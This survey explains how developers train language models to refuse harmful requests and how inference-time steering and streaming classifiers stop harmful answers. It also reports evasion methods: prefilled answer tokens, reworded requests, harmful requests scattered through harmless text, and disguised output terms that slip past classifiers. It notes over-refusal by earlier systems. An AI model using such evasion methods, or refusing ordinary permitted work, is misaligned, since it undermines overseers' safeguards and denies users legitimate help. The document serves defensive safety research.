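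*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical guarantee. Its method, HC-RLHF, first trains a model under a pessimistic cost limit. It then tests the model on prompts held back from training and calculates an upper bound on its true average cost. If the measured average is −0.5 and the margin of error is 0.3, the upper bound is −0.2, and the model meets a limit of zero. If the margin is 0.6, the upper bound is 0.1, and the model fails. The method then returns no model, and the developer might go back to the base model.

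The researchers allowed a 10% chance of releasing a model over the limit. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this never happened. A method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials, so the results support the guarantee but do not show that the failure rate is far below 10%.

HC-RLHF gained safety without giving up helpfulness. GPT-4 compared 100 pairs of answers from versions of Llama 3.2 3B trained with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF. It judged the HC-RLHF answer more helpful in 55% of pairs and less helpful in 30%, and more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. At the two strictest cost limits, only Safe RLHF produced a model that exceeded the limit, although the researchers ran only one trial at each.

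The guarantee has two large gaps as a safeguard against misuse. It covers the average cost assigned by the cost model, so it is only as good as that model's harm scores. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues note that people may reword requests to evade detection, which would weaken the guarantee, and people intent on misuse are the most likely to do this. Chua and colleagues make a similar criticism of RLHF in general. They propose learning explicit safety constraints from good and bad examples, but tested this in a text-based navigation task, which is far simpler than open conversation.

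### Putting the rules in writing

Tens of thousands of comparisons do not show what rule a model has learned, and they go out of date when a company changes its mind about what the model should refuse. Several methods therefore start from written rules and use a language model to apply them.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgements of harm with about ten written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They had the model criticise each answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it, then repeat this with other principles chosen at random. In their example, the model first helps a user break into a neighbour's wifi, then rewrites its answer to explain that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and advise against it. They then fine-tuned a model on the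 rewritten answers.

A second stage followed the usual RLHF process, except that an AI judge chose between pairs of answers according to the principles. The researchers combined these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes an attempt to fix the evasive replies of Anthropic's earlier models, which had learned to evade harmful requests because crowdworkers rewarded evasion. The new models were meant to explain their objections instead. Crowdworkers judged them at least as harmless as models trained on human judgements of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new models, because the researchers had told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless.

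Bai and colleagues admit they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Written principles make a developer's choices easier to inspect, but someone still has to make them, and the AI judge may apply a principle differently than its author intended.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) uses narrower rules. In its example of a request the model should refuse outright, an answer with a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help earns the top score of 7. An answer loses a point for each undesirable feature, such as judgemental language, and any disallowed content lowers its score to 1. The method breaks such instructions into simple statements that are true or false of an answer, and combines the results into a safety score. Developers add this score to the reward from a model trained only on helpfulness. The rules can thus specify how to refuse as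 well as when, which would be difficult to infer from comparisons alone.

In these two methods, the written rules guide the scoring of answers during training. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, trains the model to work through the rules before it answers. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), developers add the relevant safety policy to a request and instruct a model to consult it. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and a judge model with access to the policy removes unsafe examples. They then fine-tune a model on the remaining examples with the policy text deleted from the request. This model learns the content of the policy because it has to produce reasoning that applies the policy without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correctly refusing or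 complying.

### Rewarding safe partial help

Even with a good written policy, a model that must either comply or refuse relies heavily on how a request sounds. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the slightly more suspicious-sounding one.

Their alternative, safe-completions, bases safety training on the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give only general information when the details would be dangerous, and to refuse with an explanation and safer alternatives when no part of the request is safe to fulfil. OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match, and the main test became whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Under this policy, the model can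 answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

During reinforcement learning, two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and the final reward is the product of the two scores. The helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. The scores in this table are invented.

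| Response to a request for dangerous detail | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| More detail, with a borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. It also gives a bare refusal a low reward, which corrects the incentive that made earlier models evasive. One weakness, shown in the last row, is that a useful answer with a minor violation can score slightly higher than a completely safe one. Whether this happens in practice depends on how sharply the safety score falls near the limit.

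Yuan and colleagues tested the method in a controlled experiment by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed in many other respects. Three to five people reviewed each pair of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

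| Human reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answer is safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: answer is the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answer is safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answer is the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

An automated grader assessed responses to a wider set of about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the model trained with safe-completions was slightly less safe, although the researchers believe the extra failures were mostly less serious. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. Since the controlled pair showed no clear gain on malicious requests,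 the 10-point gain may come more from GPT-5's other differences than from safe-completions.

Helpfulness also rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 point, a response with safety education scores 2, and the average excludes unsafe answers. Much of the gain could therefore come from adding explanations to refusals, which makes the model more polite but does less to prevent misuse.

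Unsafe answers became less dangerous, which matters more for misuse. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point. Because all of these prompts came from ordinary use or a fixed test set, the results apply best to people who simply ask, and provide little evidence about those who keep trying after a refusal.

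*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work in which researchers train models to give explanations and safer alternatives, partly because training focused on refusal can produce shallow safeguards.

### What laboratories use now

Leading laboratories now combine several of these ideas. OpenAI built safe-completions on top of deliberative alignment for GPT-5. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports a similar aim, with training that favoured responses that were both more helpful and within policy, although Anthropic did not multiply separate scores for helpfulness and policy compliance.

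Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »*, summarised an October 2026 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*. Companies reward their models for refusing dangerous requests and penalise them for refusing harmless ones. Anthropic sets out its principles in a "constitution" and OpenAI in a "model specification". This account describes the incentives but not the algorithms, so a given model could have learned from PPO, DPO or something else. *MIT Technology Review* also concluded that such training will never make refusals completely reliable.

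## Can the same preferences be applied while the model is writing?

Developers can use a reward model's ratings to steer the choice of tokens during generation, whereas RLHF uses the ratings to change the model's weights. Both approaches aim in theory at the same distribution of answers, but steering only approximates it in practice because a reward model rates finished answers, and the decoder has to choose each token before the answer is finished.

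### The ideal distribution

The RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. For each request, the best possible model gives an answer the probability

P*(answer) = P_base(answer) × e^(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of P_base × e^(reward / β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the relation that DPO relies on, reward = β log(P* / P_base) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any model P leaves

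β log Z − β × KL divergence of P from P*

The first term is the same for every P. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*, so P* maximizes the objective.

Suppose a base model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, β is 1, and complying earns a reward of 0. Compliance then keeps its weight of 0.9, and refusal has a weight of 0.1 × e^(reward for refusing).

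| Reward advantage of refusing | Weight of complying | Weight of refusing | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 5.7% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 298 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 0.9 | 889,000 | 0.0001% |

Each extra point of reward divides the odds of compliance by about 2.7, but no finite reward reduces them to zero. With a reward advantage of 8, someone who sent the request 1,000 times could expect about three harmful answers. A mask reduces the probability to zero, but only for text that matches its rule.

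### From whole answers to single tokens

A developer could apply the formula without changing the model's weights, by drawing many answers from the base model and choosing one with probability proportional to e^(reward / β). A simpler version, called rejection sampling or best-of-K, draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work showing that this is almost optimal for the RLHF objective. But the system has to write K answers for every one it shows, and the user sees nothing until all of them are finished.

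To reach the same distribution one token at a time, the decoder would have to multiply each token's base probability by the average of e^(reward / β) over every way the base model might finish the answer. Nobody can calculate this average for a large model, and the same is true of the exact correction to a mask.

Mudgal and colleagues use a value function instead, which estimates the average reward of the finished answer from the part written so far. If a safe answer earns 1 and an unsafe one 0, the value is the probability that the answer will end up safe. Their rule for the next token is

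P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × e^(λ × value after that token)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and λ sets the strength of the steering. They prove that this is the best solution to a version of the RLHF objective that applies to one token at a time.

The token rule differs from the best solution for whole answers. Suppose that after a certain opening, the base model refuses half the time, for a reward of 5, and complies half the time, for a reward of 0. With β and λ both at 1, the exact multiplier for that opening is the average of e^5 and e^0, or about 74.7. The opening's value is its average reward, 2.5, so the token rule gives it a multiplier of e^2.5, or about 12.2, which is about a sixth of the exact one.

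### Experts and anti-experts

Some methods steer by comparing language models, without estimating a value. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one small model on non-toxic online comments, the "expert", and another on toxic comments, the "anti-expert". They combined both with a frozen base model:

P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × (P_expert(token) / P_anti-expert(token))^α

DExperts multiplies each token's base probability by the ratio of its expert to anti-expert probability, raised to the power α, and sets α to 2 for toxicity. If a token is twice as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert, its base probability is divided by four before rescaling. The decoder first discards the least likely tokens under the base model, so the experts cannot bring back a word that makes no sense in context.

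Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2 10,000 non-toxic prompts and generated 25 short continuations of each. An automated scorer rated at least one continuation as toxic for 52.0% of prompts without steering and 12.8% with it. Using the expert alone, without the base model, lowered the rate only to 46.4%, so most of the reduction came from the contrast with the anti-expert. Human raters compared single continuations and judged the steered text to be the less toxic one 10% more often than they judged GPT-2's to be. They found the two equally fluent.

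Steering also worked on a version of GPT-3 that the researchers could access only through OpenAI's API, which showed the 100 most likely tokens at each step. It reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. On GPT-2, steering matched the strongest earlier method after three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments. These 2021 results cover offensive language, which a model can often avoid by choosing a different word, and not the separate task of withholding instructions for a crime.

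SafeDecoding, introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to harmful requests. Its expert is a copy of the base model with light fine-tuning for safety, and its formula moves the base probabilities towards the expert's:

P(token) = P_base(token) + α × (P_expert(token) − P_base(token))

If "Sure" has a probability of 0.70 under the base model and 0.02 under the expert, an α of 0.9 reduces it to 0.09.

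Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) retested SafeDecoding on three models in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*. On Vicuna, an early open model with weak safety training, SafeDecoding cut the success rates of three automated jailbreak methods from 76–96% to 0–4%. But it barely helped when the attacker supplied the first ten tokens of the answer, lowering the success rate only from 66.7% to 65.8%. On Qwen3, whose training already blocked most of these attacks, SafeDecoding raised their success rate from 2.7% to 11.8%.

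It also worsened performance on ordinary tasks. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the rate of wrong decisions on XSTest, a mix of harmless and unsafe questions. NGSD is Shen and colleagues' own method.

| | No steering | SafeDecoding | NGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B: maths accuracy | 21.5% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: maths accuracy | 81.5% | 68.7% | 78.8% |
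| Qwen3 8B: maths accuracy | 93.2% | 82.3% | 93.3% |
| Vicuna 7B: XSTest errors | 14.0% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: XSTest errors | 15.6% | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 8B: XSTest errors | 13.6% | 22.0% | 15.8% |

NGSD steers only when steering seems necessary. Before answering, the base model rates the request's risk, and the rating sets α to 0.9 or 0.1. During generation, the software measures how far the base model's distribution is from the expert's and keeps a running total that decays over time. It applies the SafeDecoding formula only when the total passes a threshold. This avoided most of the loss in mathematics, although XSTest errors still rose on all three models. Shen and colleagues had an interest in SafeDecoding doing badly, but the losses are so large that this interest is unlikely to explain all of them.

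### Scoring unfinished answers

Reward-guided search uses a reward model in place of an expert. In ARGS, a method of this kind, the decoder takes the K most likely next tokens and gives each the score

P_base(token) + w × reward for the answer so far, including that token

It then picks the token with the highest score. The weight w controls how much the reward counts.

ARGS judges fragments of answers with a reward model trained on complete answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* identifies this mismatch as the reason ARGS performs poorly. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ARGS made answers more harmless but less helpful than those of the unsteered model. A variant called PARGS trains the reward model on fragments, but gives each fragment the label of the full answer it came from. These labels are often misleading, because a fragment such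 as "There are several ways to" can begin a good answer or a bad one.

One remedy is to look ahead. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, have the model continue each candidate for a few dozen tokens, score the longer text, and then choose the candidate with the highest

log P_base(answer so far) + λ × score of the answer with its continuation

Using a harmlessness score raised the share of harmless answers to a set of harmful questions from 43% to 100%. On a second set, taken from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it raised that share from 40% to 57% but lowered the share of helpful answers from 33% to 23%. Combining it with a helpfulness score brought both shares on the second set to 67%. Writing a continuation for every candidate slows generation, a problem Huang and colleagues left for later work.

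*DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2025) does not use a reward model. An operator writes a list of unwanted concepts in ordinary language, such as "violence and violent crimes". A small model converts the concepts and each candidate answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A candidate's safety score is 1 minus its similarity to the closest concept, and the decoder adds a multiple of this score to the token's probability. If even the safest candidate scores below a threshold, the system stops and returns a refusal. The method is easy to understand and edit, but similarity of subject is a crude measure of harm, because a history of a massacre and a plan for one may both be close to "violence".

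Controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues' method, trains the scorer to judge unfinished answers. In one version, the base model finishes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict that score from every point in the answer. In the other, called CD-Q, the scorer learns to match its estimate at each point to the average of its estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It learns directly from the reward model's score only at the end of an answer.

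Mudgal and colleagues tested both on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Steering each token improved helpfulness and harmlessness very little. Using the same scorer to choose between blocks of text worked much better. The model wrote several candidate blocks, the decoder kept the one with the best score, and the model continued from there. This was still not as good as best-of-K on this task. But when the goal was only to write longer replies, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did as well as choosing among 50 complete answers.

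The weak token-level result may be due to the scorer. CD-Q's choice between two complete answers matched people's preference 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from and 50% for guessing. Judging unfinished answers should be even harder.

### Setting the price of harm

Combining helpfulness and safety into a single reward makes the trade-off between them hard to see. Safe RLHF sets this trade-off during training through a multiplier, λ, which controls how heavily the objective penalizes harm and is separate from the strength of steering. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which finds this penalty weight without training the language model.

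The frozen model writes several answers to each of a small set of prompts, and separate models score them for reward and cost. For any λ, the software can reweight these answers by e^((reward − λ × cost) / β) and calculate their weighted average cost. A higher λ never raises that average, so a simple search finds the lowest λ that keeps it within the developers' limit. The decoder then uses reward − λ × cost as its score.

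In the earlier example, a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. If the base model complies 90% of the time and β is 1, a λ of 1.96 brings the average cost to zero. The model would still comply a third of the time, because the cost of two refusals offsets that of one harmful answer. As with Safe RLHF, the meaning of the limit depends heavily on how developers scale the costs.

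The calculation is exact for methods that choose between complete answers, but it is only a rule of thumb for token-level steering. The same experiments on the 3-billion-parameter Llama also compared steering with training. When separate reward and cost models judged the results, best-of-K with LARA's λ gave the best balance of any steering method and was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, trained models generally beat steered ones, and changing λ made little difference to best-of-K.

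The LARA researchers attribute the discrepancy to GPT-4o-mini, which tended to give an answer similar marks for helpfulness and harmlessness (a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised judges). Another possible explanation is that λ mostly improved the scores given by models similar to those that guided the steering.

### Filtering tokens by their value

Multiplying probabilities by e^(λ × value) changes the distribution at almost every step, including in answers that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, replace the multiplication with a threshold. Here the value V is the probability that the answer will end up safe if the base model continues from that point. The rule removes every token for which V is below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

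P(token) ∝ P_base(token) if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

This method masks tokens that a learned estimate of safety scores low, instead of using a list of words or a grammar. The resulting distribution is the closest to the base model, by KL divergence, of all distributions that exclude those tokens.

The next table compares it with controlled decoding for three possible tokens, using invented numbers, a c of 0.5 and a λ of 2.

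| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| *Risky step:* value | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Value filter | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| *Safe step:* value | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Value filter | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The filter removes token A at the risky step and changes nothing at the safe step. Controlled decoding still picks token A at the risky step more than a fifth of the time.

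The software draws one token from the base model, without checking the whole vocabulary. A small neural network then uses the language model's internal activations to estimate the value of the answer with that token added. If the estimate is at least the threshold c, the software keeps the token. Otherwise, it draws more candidates, up to 40 in the main experiments, and keeps the first that passes. If none passes, it uses the candidate with the highest estimated value, even though that value is below c.

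With exact values, Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering never makes answers less safe on average. They also limit how often it interferes needlessly, meaning that the value falls below c during an answer that would have ended up safe. If p is the base model's probability of answering a given prompt safely, then

probability of needless intervention ≤ c / (1 − c) × mean of (1 − p) / p

with the mean taken over safe answers.

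The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V) / V. Among answers that will end safely, the expected odds after the next token equal the current odds. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting level. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the odds start at 1 to 9. For V to fall below a c of 0.5, the odds must rise more than ninefold, which happens in at most 11% of safe answers. If c is 0.2, they must rise more than 36-fold, which happens in at most 2.8% of safe answers.

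The limit is useful only if the base model is already fairly safe. If p is 0.5 and c is 0.5, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. The limit also assumes exact values, but the estimates in the experiments were off by roughly 13 to 20 percentage points on a standard measure of calibration.

Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold, c, from data. They collect safe answers from the base model, note the lowest estimated value in each, and choose c so that only a target share of these minimums falls below it. For a target of 5%, c is close to the 5th percentile of the minimums. This guarantees the target rate even if the estimates are poor, provided new prompts resemble the ones used to set c. The method does not guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of harmful answers.

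### How well value filtering worked

The tests used small open models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and three sets of safety prompts. The table shows the share of answers judged harmless and the rate of needless intervention that the researchers allowed.

| Prompt set | Base model | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Needless intervention allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
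| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

These gains are much less impressive given the last column, which shows that the filter could alter between 45% and 85% of answers that were already safe. That is hard to reconcile with the aim of selective steering. Controlled decoding also ran at a λ of 0.2, the weakest setting the researchers tried. Since values lie between 0 and 1, that setting can favour the safest token over the most dangerous one by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. The researchers chose the settings to put both methods under a similar safety constraint, but the comparison is little evidence of what stronger controlled decoding could do. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is clear.

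Results on HH-RLHF at other settings show the trade-off more fully.

| Needless intervention allowed | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 69 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 62 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45 |

At 5%, the filter did not measurably improve on the base model's 84%. On BeaverTails, the same setting gave 86.5%, compared with 86% without the filter. Some of the drop in helpfulness is intended, because the judge counted complying with a harmful request as helpful and refusing as unhelpful.

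That judge, Llama 3.1 8B, had also labelled the data used to train the value estimator. The filter may therefore have learned some of the judge's mistakes, which the evaluation would then count as successes. The researchers agreed with the judge on 91.4% of 280 answers, so its error rate is about as large as some of the gains.

Filtering can also make an individual answer worse. In one published example, a user asked how to manipulate people emotionally. The base model alone began cautiously, then warned about the damage manipulation does. When the filter rejected a token partway through, the model instead said it would help readers prevent manipulation, then listed manipulation tactics.

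### How steering compares with training

Most of the work in RLHF happens before release, and the trained model then runs at its normal speed. Steering adds computation to every answer. DExperts needs three models to compute each token, and best-of-K needs K complete answers. Value filtering takes much less computation because its estimator is small, though its strictest setting was about a third slower than its mildest. Steering also still requires some training. For HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues trained the estimator on 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, or 120,000 answers in all.

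Preferences applied while the model is writing are easier to revise than those trained into it. With DIESEL, an operator can add a concept by typing it. Mudgal and colleagues combined a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness with one for length, and could change the balance without retraining either scorer. Their scorer also worked on a larger PaLM 2 model that it had not been trained for. An estimator that reads one model's internal activations, however, will generally need retraining for another model.

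Both approaches depend on accurate judgements of harm. A flawed reward model affects the language model during training, so developers can test the result before releasing it, whereas the scorer used in steering makes new errors as each answer is written. Einbinder and colleagues calculate that if value estimates are off by up to 0.1, controlled decoding can put up to 46% of the probability on the wrong tokens in a single step with a λ of 10, and up to 10% with a λ of 2. A threshold is affected only by errors on tokens whose values are close to it, but if there are many such tokens, it can do worse than controlled decoding. The choice of expert model matters just as much. When Shen and colleagues tried two different experts in SafeDecoding on Vicuna, the success rate of one jailbreak method rose from 0% to 46% with one and 92% with the other.

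The evidence is mixed on whether steering or training works better. Safe RLHF beat every steering method in the LARA experiments, whereas Mudgal and colleagues found that choosing between blocks beat PPO and another training method at the same divergence from the base model. The models tested were all far smaller than today's leading ones. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Adding block-by-block steering to a DPO-trained model gave about the same results with 8 candidates per block as steering alone did with 32.

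Steering is also easier to turn off or reverse. Whoever runs the model controls the steering, as with any other rule in the decoder, so someone with a downloaded copy can delete the scorer or swap the expert and anti-expert in DExperts. Liu and colleagues warn that their method could be used to produce hateful text. DeAL is designed to let users supply their own goals. When Huang and colleagues used it to steer only for helpfulness, the share of harmless answers to harmful questions fell from 43% to 20%.

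## How do commercial systems stop a harmful answer midway?

Developers can leave the choice of tokens to the model and add a streaming classifier, a second program that scores an answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score gets too high. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two versions of its system, Constitutional Classifiers.

### How the classifier decides to stop

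*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer without the prompt and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software ends the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also stops more harmless ones.

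Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier's scores after four sentences would be 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.30. The system stops after the third sentence, so the user never sees the fourth, which might have shown that the answer was harmless. Because a stop is final, the later stages of training use the highest score so far instead of the latest one. This makes the classifier less likely to raise its score before there is good evidence about the whole answer.

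The score is close to the reverse of the value function in steering. A steering method would make the risky third sentence less likely and continue the answer, while a streaming classifier can only end it. The classifier therefore leaves answers that stay below the threshold unchanged, avoiding the distortions that masks and steering can cause, but it can't improve a bad answer. Anthropic's researchers have suggested, as future work, using the classifier's signals to help choose tokens, which would make it a form of steering.

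When a system stops an answer midway, the user has already seen the text before the stop. To measure how often that text is harmful, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer flagged by the output classifier at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the visible part was already harmful. In an earlier test, a programming error also let people receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

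### Training data from written rules

The name comes from the "constitution", a set of written rules that describe harmful and harmless content. Here the rules are used to generate training data for the detectors, whereas Constitutional AI uses such rules to train the model that answers users. In one constitution, harmful content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals, while harmless content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines.

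A language model without harmlessness training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers then expand this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques, and they have a model invent further attacks. They also add ordinary harmless material from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new data without collecting thousands of human judgements.

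The rules describing harmless content matter as much as those describing harmful content, because without them the classifier would tend to flag anything that resembled its subject. The chemical-weapons constitution lists requests for help with phishing scams and Ponzi schemes as harmless, because its classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons. The model's own training or another detector has to handle those requests.

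### How well the first version worked

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten set questions. Answers were scored against a list of expected details, and one counted if it scored at least half as high as an unrestricted model's answers. Participants knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

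They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all reports combined. Even these scores may be too high, because the most successful reports mostly exploited the grading, either by making the questions sound almost harmless or by eliciting very long answers that earned marks through length.

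The focus on universal jailbreaks rests on the idea that a complicated weapon takes many steps and that a novice can't tell when an answer is wrong. In the researchers' simplified model, each step succeeds 95% of the time with full help and 50% of the time with half the detail. If an attacker gets full help on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, as the best participant's results suggest, the average success rate is 77% per step. The chance of completing ten steps is then 7%, compared with 60% if the attacker had full help on every step. However, real steps are not independent, and people can ask follow-up questions when something fails.

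On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model trained only to be helpful and 14% against one also trained to be harmless. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Safety training made little difference on these prompts, but participants had written them to get past the whole system, and had often changed the questions so much that even the helpful-only model seldom gave a harmful answer.

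The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built an improved version with smaller classifiers, more rules defining harmless content, and new thresholds. They tested it with automated jailbreak attempts on chemical-weapons questions. They kept only attempts that worked on a helpful-only model, and these used techniques that were not in the classifiers' augmented training data.

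| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Safety training alone | With the improved classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success rate | 86% | under 5% |
| Added refusals on Claude.ai | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | – | 23.7% |

The 86% is much higher than the earlier 14% because this test left out the failed attacks. The added refusals were about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, although the increase was larger for chemistry questions. Almost all the added cost came from reading prompts. In the traffic used for the estimate, the average prompt, including earlier conversation and documents, had about 19,300 tokens, and the average answer had about 600.

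These results are limited because nobody ran the large human test on the improved version. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

### Judging the whole exchange

Further attacks showed a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could hide a harmful request from the input classifier by scattering it through harmless material. They could also have the model answer in disguised terms whose meaning depended on the prompt, which the output classifier did not see.

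Such disguises can make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, two attacks of this general type lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The loss varied so much that the researchers expected attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their solution is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then repeatedly scores the answer as the model writes it, taking the prompt into account. It can therefore flag an innocent-looking word in the answer if the prompt has given that word another meaning. A harmful request split into pieces is also easier to detect once the model starts to combine them in its answer.

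An exchange classifier increased the compute the safeguard needed by about 50%, because a larger model now had to process the answers. The researchers reduced this compute in two steps. They first put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. False alarms from the smaller classifier are acceptable because a flag only sends the exchange to the larger one, which determines whether to refuse. About 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier.

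They then replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of internal numbers that the model already calculates to write its answer. For one open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

As with PARGS, the training labels describe whole texts, so an opening shared by a safe answer and a dangerous one can get conflicting labels. If training treated every token equally, the probe would learn to score that opening at about 0.5. The researchers therefore give more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely harmful, so it can score the opening as harmless with little penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word can't get an answer flagged as harmful.

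In the final system, the probe monitors every answer and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Combining them works better than using either alone because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes. In one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 550 of every 10,000 requests to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 5.

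The researchers had people try to get each design to answer eight weapons questions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if, on more than five of the questions, it got answers that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's.
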